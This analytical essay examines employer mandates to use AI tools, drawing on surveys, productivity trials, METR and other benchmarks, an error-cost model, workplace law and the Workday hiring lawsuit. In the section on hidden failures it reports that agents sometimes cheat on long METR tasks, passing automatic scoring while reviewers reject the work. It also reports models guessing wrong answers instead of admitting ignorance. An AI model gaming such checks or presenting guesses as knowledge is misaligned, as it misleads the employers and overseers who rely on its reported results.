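In mid-2025 Julia Liuson, head of the Microsoft division behind the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, told her staff that "using AI is no longer optional". ITPro's *If you thought RTO battles were bad* reports that she also urged managers to judge employees by their use of AI. That August Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said he had fired engineers who ignored a deadline to start using AI coding tools and had no good excuse. Jordamøn (2026), in *Adopt or Else*, lists rules that other large companies had adopted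 by February 2026.

| Employer | What it expects | What may depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Accenture | Senior staff use its main AI tools, and it tracks their weekly logins | Promotion |
| Amazon | 80% weekly use of its AI coding tools | It monitors adoption |
| Block | Every employee uses generative AI daily | Performance evaluation |
| KPMG | Staff use AI | A grade in the 2026 performance review |
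| Meta | "AI-driven impact" | Performance evaluation |

A Meta spokesperson told IT Brew (*Most companies are requiring employees to use AI*, 2026) that the company looks at what employees achieve with AI tools and doesn't base reviews on usage.

The most quoted survey is AI Resume Builder's 2025 poll of 1,295 American business leaders. It found that 58% of their companies required AI use, and that 10% of those companies (about 75) fired employees who refused. The 58% includes companies that require only some staff to use AI, and AI Resume Builder benefits when AI looks like a requirement for getting hired. Mandates are clearly common, but I wouldn't rely on the exact percentage.

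Rules like these increase usage, but some of it is fake. Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, studied a medical-device company that required about 5,000 employees to send its AI assistant at least 200 queries a month. Many stopped almost exactly at 200, and 31% of the queries were repeats or unrelated to work. The company then cut the target to 100, branch by branch, which let the researchers compare branches before and after. Queries fell by 30%, and repeated or off-task queries accounted for about 90% of the drop. Monthly sales per sales employee rose by 7%.

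The company kept its mandate but halved the number, a milder reversal than the headlines suggest. Other bosses have turned against particular uses of AI. *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the head of a tech recruiting company banned AI-written internal messages after her staff flooded her with them. The Washington Post reported in November that some employers still require staff to use a set number of tokens, the units of text an LLM processes. Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026) quotes the main critic in the Post article, Arvind Karunakaran of Stanford, who points out that people can use a lot of tokens "without creating a lot of value".

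Requiring employees to use AI also distorts the evidence about its reliability. Enriquez (2026) interviewed 50 middle managers for *In Weak Job Market, Middle Managers Increasingly Forced to Feign AI Success*, which describes managers who wrote an error-free draft themselves and told their bosses that an AI tool had done it. Employees who must use an AI assistant may tell their employer what they think is safe to say about how well it works, so tests by outsiders are more useful.

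### Whole pieces of work

The Remote Labor Index comes close to measuring what an employer pays for. Mazeika and colleagues (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025) gave AI agents the briefs and files from projects that freelancers had been paid to complete, then had people judge whether each result was at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, compared with about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

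That is a large improvement in 13 months, but a client who gave every project to the best model would still have to reject nearly six in ten. The test is harder than most office use because the agent works without anyone correcting it along the way.

The research group Epoch AI marked AI work by hand against the standard it expects of its own employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that none of six recent models reached that standard on any task drawn from Epoch's work. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks. None of the work was usable, at least without an employee to finish it, so an average of 82% doesn't mean that 82% of the work was usable.

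Epoch's staff are specialists, so AI might satisfy an employer with simpler work sooner. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On AutomationBench, which tests business workflows that are closer to ordinary office work, the best model scored 53.9% and Fable 5.2 scored 51.4%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

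Models do worst on tasks whose answers cannot be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it, so this weakness may not last. METR had only a few such tasks, which makes the speed of improvement hard to predict.

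### How long a job can AI finish?

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. To calculate it, METR times skilled people on software tasks, runs an AI agent on each task six times, and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the task length at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts success 80% of the time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both horizons from METR's data file.

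| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

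The longest time-horizon estimates are the least certain. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, so the 50% horizon for Mythos Preview could be anywhere from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR has since added longer tasks, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish jobs that take a person about a working week. The length of task that AI can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

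An 80% success rate is still poor for an employee who has to sign the result. METR uses a logistic curve, in which the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time the task doubles in length. The two Mythos figures determine the curve, and extending it to higher success rates gives 95% on tasks of about 27 minutes and 99% on tasks of about three and a half minutes. A model with a 17-hour horizon would therefore be dependable only on very small jobs.

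Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data with a more flexible curve and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. If this holds for newer models, an employer can't raise AI's success rate from 95% to 99% by splitting half-hour jobs into smaller pieces. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, the task length at which AI succeeds 99% of the time, because estimating it would require many more very short tasks.

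Records of real work give much shorter horizons. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the author and investor Ramez Naam, uses figures that OpenAI and Google have released about tasks inside their own companies. It puts the 80% horizon at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for vague or impossible requests. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

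Part of that gap comes from how people measure the length of a task. METR's timings come from skilled people who are new to the project, and someone who knows it well might be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave a gap of three or four times. METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and a checkable answer, which managers' requests often lack. Naam's figures cover research at AI companies, so a firm that writes routine letters may do better than his 9 minutes.

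### Does the work get faster or better?

A few researchers have run controlled trials, mostly with older models. Noy and Zhang (2023) gave 453 professionals short writing tasks, such as press releases and delicate emails, and let half of them use ChatGPT. That half took 40% less time, and independent markers rated their work 18% higher. This is the best evidence in favour of the drafting assistant, although the tasks required little knowledge of a particular client and involved few facts that ChatGPT could get wrong.

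Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants using it finished 25% faster and produced better work. On one task the researchers chose because GPT-4 would get it wrong, consultants without AI were right 84% of the time, and those with it were right 19 percentage points less often. The consultants were not told which kind of task they were doing.

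In 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on software they already knew well. It randomly decided whether they could use AI on each of 246 real tasks. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and after the trial they still believed it had made them 20% faster. Employers' surveys of staff may therefore overstate the time AI saves.

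METR's follow-up in February 2026, which used newer tools, suggested that AI saved time. Programmers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, but both estimates were uncertain enough that a small slowdown was still possible. Many programmers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the trial probably missed some of the work where AI helps most. The 2025 slowdown is therefore a poor guide to current models. The finding that people misjudge their own speed doesn't depend on the model in the same way.

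Speed also depends on what counts as finished. METR (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet work on real software projects, and its code passed the maintainers' own tests 38% of the time. When METR reviewed the code as a maintainer would, it found missing documentation, thin testing and code that was hard to maintain, and none of it was ready to use as it stood.

### Who repairs the mistakes?

None of these trials counted the time of the person who receives the work. In 2025 the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford's Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 American office workers about "workslop", AI-written work that looks finished but leaves the recipient to do the thinking. About 40% had received some in the previous month, and they estimated that each case took them almost two hours to deal with. That estimate may be too high, because people remember annoying work better than smooth work. But if a colleague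 saves 30 minutes by sending an unchecked draft, the office loses time whenever the recipient spends more than 30 minutes fixing it.

Employees can lose their supervisors' trust by using AI, even when their work is good or their company requires them to use it. Tangermann describes experiments in which supervisors decided whether to trust an employee's report knowing only whether the employee had used AI. They trusted 68% of employees who hadn't used it and 24% of those who had.

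Sometimes nobody in the office notices a mistake. The Deloitte Australia report with the invented court quotation was a review, worth about A$440,000, for the employment department. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed the false references. Deloitte corrected the report and refunded the last instalment of its fee.

In February 2025 a federal judge in Wyoming fined three lawyers over a filing in a lawsuit against Walmart that cited nine cases, eight of which didn't exist. A lawyer at the large injury firm Morgan & Morgan had used AI to find the cases, and the other two had let their names go on the filing without checking it. The judge held the lawyers responsible even though the AI tool was the firm's own platform.

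Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. It had more than 500 entries by late 2025, many of them involving people who represented themselves. The database doesn't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many filings people have written with AI, and it contains only the inventions that a court noticed.

### Which tasks fail, and does the failure show?

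Suppose an AI assistant handles 100 jobs a week for an office, 80 routine letters and 20 budget summaries. It gets 99% of the letters right but only 55% of the summaries. Its average is 90%, and about nine of its ten failures each week are in the summaries. An employee who knows only the average will check the letters too much and the summaries too little.

AI's completion rates differ widely by kind of work, according to figures drawn partly from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March.

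| Kind of work at OpenAI | Estimated success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code that runs finished models | 25% |

Reliability also varies among tasks of the same kind and length. For example, METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its average success rate was near 50%, but for most of these tasks, an employee who had already tried the same one with GPT-5 would know what to expect.

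GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a test of spreadsheet analysis correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). This newer figure doesn't show whether the model fails the same questions every time. A model that always got the same 62.5% right and always failed the others would produce that result, and so would a model with a 91% chance of answering each question correctly on each attempt (0.91⁵ ≈ 0.62). As with the earlier pair of assistants that both scored 90%, users can work around the failures only if the same questions fail every time.

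An obvious failure, such as a file that won't open, takes up some of the employee's time, but a hidden one can reach the client. OpenAI's researchers found that agents often needed close supervision because work that looked complete could contain mistakes that took substantial correction. Agents also sometimes cheat. Metavert reports that in METR's tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that the automatic scoring had passed. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's estimate of the 50% horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR didn't consider either number reliable.

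Epoch found that models preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking the AI to check its own draft is a weak safeguard. Human checkers, in turn, are prone to automation bias.

Hidden failures often come from facts that a model doesn't know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and counts how often they give a wrong answer instead of admitting that they don't know. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra, at its highest effort setting, guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. In late October the figure was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

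Suppose two assistants each know the answers to 800 of an office's 1,000 questions. One guesses on 59% of the rest and gives 118 wrong answers, so about one in eight of its answers is wrong. The other guesses on 4% and gives 8 wrong answers, or about one in 100. Both would score 80% on a test that counts only correct answers.

Real models also differ in how much they know, and an assistant that can look things up should need to guess less often. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, argues in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the remaining gaps in the best models are no longer mainly simple errors or hallucinations. The guessing rates suggest that this is a little premature for hallucinations. If he is right about the rest, employees will have a harder job, because they can't look up whether a report has missed the main point the way they can look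 up an invented reference.

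## What should an employer show before making AI use a condition of employment?

Employers already have to justify some of the tools and tests they require at work. Safety law covers equipment, aviation rules cover the software tools that engineers rely on, and American discrimination law covers hiring and promotion tests. These rules contain most of what a fair requirement to use an AI drafting assistant would need, though they were not written for that purpose.

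### Equipment, tools and tests

Britain's *Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1998* require employers to provide equipment suitable for its purpose, and to use it only for work and in conditions it suits. Staff and their supervisors must have training, as well as instructions that cover the conditions of use, foreseeable abnormal situations, and anything the employer has learned from experience. Control systems must allow for the faults the employer can expect in use.

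These duties fit the chlorine AI well, but they hardly affect the office assistant, because "suitable" here concerns only health and safety. An employer could still copy them by naming the tasks the assistant suits, describing its usual mistakes and training people to find them. Few employers seem to do much training. *The AI Conscientious Objector*, a blog post by the British payroll company Cintra, cites a government-backed survey from 2026 in which about a third of UK adults had used AI at work in the past month, but the large majority of the workforce had received no formal AI training in the previous year.

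Aviation requires tool qualification unless somebody fully verifies the tool's output, as EASA restated in September 2026. Pothon's *Dissimilar tools* explains that engineers can do this by combining reviews, analyses and automated checks by other tools, as long as these together satisfy every objective that applies to the output. In an office, an employee who reads a draft for tone hasn't verified its references. A program could look them up, but the employer would need some evidence that the program works, because it might miss an invented one.

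By this standard, the employer has to give staff time to check everything that matters in a draft or prove that the assistant can be trusted without a check. Such proof is close to impossible for an LLM run by an outside provider, because engineers qualify a particular tool for a particular project and the provider can change the model at any time. There may eventually be an agreed method for qualifying these tools. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), from a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, lists an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools in the draft ISO 22440 standard.

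Discrimination law becomes relevant once an employer grades people on their use of AI. In the United States, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission enforces the federal law, and its *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978) cover any measure an employer uses to decide whom to hire, promote, demote or keep. They would plausibly cover a count of weekly AI logins if promotion depended on it.

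Employers have to justify a measure that has an adverse impact, which usually means that one race, sex or ethnic group succeeds at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most successful group. Suppose a company considers AI use when deciding promotions, and promotes 150 of its 500 eligible men (30%) and 105 of its 500 eligible women (21%). The women's rate is only 70% of the men's, so the company would have to show that its measure is related to doing the job well.

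Many companies with AI mandates would struggle to produce that evidence. The EEOC does not accept promotional literature, testimonials, or data on how often people use a procedure. An employer may rely on a vendor's study only if the people studied did substantially the same work as the employer's staff.

Scores on the measure of AI use also must not influence the performance ratings that the employer uses to validate it. If managers rate frequent AI users highly because they use AI often, those ratings can't prove that AI use makes people better at their jobs. The EEOC advises against decisions based on skills that people normally learn in a brief orientation, and typing requests to a chatbot may be such a skill.

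The guidelines don't cover age or disability, and they don't require an employer to validate a measure that has no adverse impact. They may also be withdrawn soon. National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026) reports that on October 16 the EEOC sent the White House a rule withdrawing its guidance on adverse impact and validation, with effect planned for January 2027. The statute would still require a measure with a disparate impact to be "job-related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity", but employers would no longer have the EEOC's guidance on how to meet that requirement.

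### When required use pays

An employer could satisfy all these standards and still require a tool that wastes everyone's time. Requiring AI for a task pays when

time by hand > drafting time + checking time + (chance of a missed error × cost of the error).

Suppose a letter takes 30 minutes to write by hand. With the assistant, it takes 2 minutes to draft and 12 to check, and 2% of the checked letters still go out with a serious error. If each error takes 4 hours to fix, errors add an average of 4.8 minutes per letter, for a total of 18.8 minutes, so the assistant saves about 11 minutes a letter. If each error takes 40 hours to fix, errors add 48 minutes, the total is 62, and the office should write its letters by hand. The two methods take the same time when an error takes a little over 13 hours to fix.

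The 12 minutes of checking need justifying too. Suppose 4% of letters would go out with a serious error if nobody checked them.

| Cost of a missed error | By hand | AI, checked | AI, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 30 minutes | 18.8 minutes | 11.6 minutes |
| 12 hours | 30 minutes | 28.4 minutes | 30.8 minutes |
| 40 hours | 30 minutes | 62 minutes | 98 minutes |

With these figures, checking the assistant's work takes more time than it saves when each error wastes little time, and writing by hand is best when each error wastes a lot. Using the assistant and checking its work is best only in a narrow range between the two. Better checking would widen that range because fewer errors would remain.

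An employer can easily underestimate the harm from an error if it counts only its own hours. Much of the harm falls on the client who acts on a false statement in a letter, or the colleague who has to rewrite a bad report.

The table also assumes that people make no serious errors. If 1% of letters written without the assistant contain one, the 40-hour row becomes 54 minutes without the assistant and 62 with the checked assistant. Working without it still takes less time, but the break-even point moves from about 13 hours to about 27. An employer that has never checked its staff's unaided work for errors doesn't know which figure applies.

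Quotas can invalidate the calculation. At 14 minutes a letter, an employee can finish about 34 letters in an eight-hour day. An employer that sets a quota of 60 leaves 8 minutes for each letter and comes close to choosing the unchecked column, regardless of its written policy.

### Proposed thresholds

The same rule gives a limit on missed errors. Before accounting for errors, the assistant saves 16 minutes per letter (30 − 14), so the highest acceptable error rate is 16 minutes divided by the time lost to each missed error. If an error loses 4 hours, the limit is 1 in 15. The limits below are a proposal that no regulator has adopted. They are rounded to stricter figures than the calculation gives, and the zero-failure rule gives the number of drafts needed to support each one.

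| Work | Assumed cost of a missed error | Missed errors, at most | Approved drafts to mark, with none found | Should AI be compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal notes | 4 hours | 1 in 20 | 60 | It can be |
| Routine letters to clients | 40 hours | 1 in 200 | 600 | Only with protected checking time |
| Contracts, budgets and published reports | 400 hours | 1 in 2,000 | 6,000 | Only after a long or shared trial |
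| Medical or legal work that could injure a patient or lose a case | 4,000 hours | 1 in 20,000 | 60,000 | Normally no |

The employer is counting errors that remain after an employee has approved a draft, so a second person has to mark each draft. At 12 minutes per draft, marking takes 120 hours for routine letters and 1,200 for contracts. The EEOC encourages employers to cooperate on validation studies, and several firms that do the same work with the same model version could share the marking. An office that writes 100 drafts a day would need 600 working days to produce enough drafts for the last row of the table, and the provider would probably retire the model before then.

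Hours are a poor measure of an injury to a patient. A hospital could also object that the last row would keep a helpful tool away from doctors who make mistakes without it. This is a good objection, since physicians in some trials were more accurate with AI. A hospital should therefore also be able to require the AI if its own clinicians make fewer serious errors with it than without it, in a trial that includes cases where the AI is wrong. Diagnostic errors are common enough for a trial of reasonable size to measure the difference.

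The employer should run the trial in the office that will use the assistant, on that office's ordinary work. A manager can randomly assign each letter to be written with or without AI, time both, and have someone grade the letters without knowing which were written with AI. Staff shouldn't estimate the time saved, because programmers in METR's study believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. The requirement should apply only to the kinds of task that passed the trial.

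Before the requirement begins, the employer should publish the types of error found in the trial and roughly how often each occurred, as the British rules on foreseeable abnormal situations would suggest. "Invents a reference in 1 letter in 150" is far more useful to the person checking than a warning that AI can make mistakes. The workload target should include time for checking.

Staff also need a way to report faults to someone who can suspend the requirement for that kind of task, and the reports shouldn't count against them in performance reviews. When the provider changes the model, the requirement should lapse until the employer has repeated the trial.

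### The employers' reasons

Some employers require AI because people often won't learn a new tool until they have to, and the first weeks with one are usually the least rewarding. Someone who gave up on a weak model in 2024 may be wrong about a current one. These are good reasons for compulsory training and a compulsory trial with an end date, but not for continuing to require AI of people who have learned to use it properly and found that it doesn't help with their work.

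An employer might also require AI use for consistency. If every letter comes from one assistant, the office can keep one log and run the same reference check on each letter, and staff are less likely to paste client data into an unapproved chatbot. But the employer gets most of that security benefit by approving only one tool, without requiring anyone to use it. Consistent use also means the assistant's weaknesses can appear in every letter the office sends.

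Employers also want a return on what they have spent. A company with 1,000 licences at $30 a month pays $360,000 a year, and its managers will be annoyed if half the licences sit idle. But the company pays the same amount whether or not employees use them. If the assistant slows each of the 500 reluctant employees by five minutes a day, making them use it wastes more than 10,000 working hours a year, and the company would do better to cancel the idle licences.

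The best argument for a mandate is that a company can't find out whether a tool works if only enthusiasts use it. A three-month trial with all employees would settle the question and give the company evidence to show anyone who objected.

### Who answers for the mistakes

A client who receives a false statement doesn't need to establish whether a person or a program wrote it. In the United States and Britain, an employer is generally liable for negligent work its staff do on the job, and AI providers' terms usually disclaim responsibility for accuracy. Deloitte itself refunded part of its fee to the Australian government. Professionals can also be personally responsible. The Wyoming judge fined the lawyers themselves for the invented cases, even though their firm had supplied the AI tool.

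The law varies more on whether the employer or the employee bears the loss. In 1957 Britain's House of Lords confirmed that an employer can recover a loss from the careless employee who caused it, though insurers then agreed not to use this right in ordinary cases. California's Labor Code requires employers to cover losses that employees incur by following the employer's directions.

Most employees are more likely to face discipline than a lawsuit over an AI error they missed. A fair policy would consider how long the employee had to check the output. If the employer allowed 12 minutes and a careful colleague would also have missed the error in that time, the employer should take the blame. Employers can test what a careful colleague would catch by planting errors in the output.

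### May a worker refuse?

American employees usually have no right to refuse to use AI. *Can an Employee Request Exemptions From Using AI?*, by the human-resources consultancy The AR Group, explains that no federal law specifically covers AI at work, so employers may require it as long as they comply with labour, privacy and discrimination law. Most American employment is "at will", so an employee who refuses can lose the job even if the tool is unreliable. Federal law protects employees who complain together about working conditions, with or without a union, but it generally doesn't protect staff who stay at work and decline to use the tool.

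Religion is the main exception. National Law Review's *The Mark of the Bot* (2026) explains that employers must accommodate religious beliefs unless doing so would impose an undue hardship. Some employers have already received requests to avoid AI. In 2023 the Supreme Court made such requests harder to reject by requiring employers to show substantial costs. Pope Leo XIV compared AI to the Tower of Babel in an encyclical, and Solowey, Steinberg and Evans expect it to encourage more requests (*Flashpoints In Focus*, 2026).

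*When Faith Meets the Algorithm*, by the Canadian law firm Lerners, gives the example of a professional who must produce first drafts with AI but refuses, believing that a person shouldn't delegate judgement to a machine. The break-even rule helps here because it lets the employer estimate how much extra time an exemption would take. In the 4-hour example, writing by hand takes 11 extra minutes per letter. That is trivial for someone who writes one letter a day, but almost half the working day for someone who writes 20.

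In Britain, employees must follow lawful and reasonable instructions, and a tribunal can decide whether dismissing someone for refusing was fair. An employer that had run a successful local trial would have a much stronger case that its instruction was reasonable. The Equality Act also protects religious beliefs and some serious philosophical ones. A deep ethical objection to AI might qualify, but an opinion that a particular assistant writes poor letters would not.

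EU law does more to give workers' representatives a say before a tool is introduced than to give individuals a right to refuse it. A 1989 directive requires employers to consult workers about how new technology will affect their health and safety, and the AI Act will require employers to inform workers before using a high-risk system on them.

German works councils, the elected bodies that represent employees within a company, also have a say over technology that can monitor staff. In 2024 a Hamburg labour court refused to block a company's policy of letting staff use ChatGPT voluntarily through their own accounts, partly because the company couldn't monitor that use. A court would probably rule differently if an employer required AI use and tracked logins.

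Union contracts can go further than any of these laws. The Writers Guild of America's 2023 agreement with the Hollywood studios allowed writers to use AI with the company's consent but barred companies from requiring it. Politico's agreement with its journalists required 60 days' notice of new AI tools and human oversight, and in 2025 an arbitrator found that the company had broken it. These agreements protect only workers whose unions are strong enough to win them, and most American private-sector workers have no union.

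### When the AI judges the worker

Job applicants may have to accept an AI system's judgement without ever seeing it. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He says companies using its tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs, in several cases within hours. The three functions at issue compare the skills on a CV with those in the job advertisement, grade how well an application fits, and search for past applicants to suggest, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026).

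Workday denies discriminating. It says that its tools consider only qualifications, that it tests them for bias, and that its customers "maintain full control of their hiring process", as a spokesperson told ITPro (*‘The claims in the suit are false’*).

The court has not decided whether Workday's tools discriminate, but it has let most of the case proceed. It rejected the argument that Workday is an employment agency. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) reports that the court accepted that Workday could be the employers' agent, because the employers had plausibly handed over to it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. In June 2026 the judge also allowed claims under California law from people who live elsewhere. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* (2026) explains that the applicants say Workday designed,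 trained and ran the tools from its California headquarters.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination part of the case. Workday argues that the federal age law doesn't let applicants sue over unintentional discrimination, and two federal appeals courts have agreed, according to HR Dive, a trade publication.

The parties now dispute whether millions of applicants can sue together. The plaintiffs argue that Workday's software applies the same screening logic to everyone, so a court can decide once whether it discriminates. In November 2026 Workday replied that each customer sets up the software differently and makes its own decisions, and that most customers never used the skills comparison. The judge will hear arguments in March 2027.

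If Workday is right that its tool behaves differently at each company, each employer needs a separate test and couldn't rely on Workday's general bias tests. The EEOC's guidelines limit borrowed studies to similar jobs for the same reason. If the applicants are right, one vendor's study could cover many employers, but one fault could also cause all of them to reject the same people. Either way, the employer stays responsible. In *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, the employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb told Giella (2026) that letting claims against vendors proceed "doesn't take the employer off the hook".

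Aviation's rule for tools would be strict about hiring software that rejects applicants automatically. A recruiter who reads every application provides at least some check on the software's ranking. If nobody reads the applications the software rejects, its output goes unverified, and the employer should have to prove that the software is reliable for that job. Hiring records alone won't prove this, because a company never learns how well the people it rejected would have worked. Recruiters would have to read a random sample of the rejected applications without seeing the software's grades.

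Federal regulators are unlikely to demand such a test soon. In September 2025 the EEOC told its offices to close complaints based only on disparate impact, according to The Independent's *Civil rights agency drops a key tool used to investigate workplace discrimination*, although applicants can still sue. Illinois and New Jersey have their own rules on AI in employment decisions. Experts cited in Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent* suggest that lawsuits are rare partly because many applicants don't know that software was involved. Since October, Connecticut has required companies to tell them.
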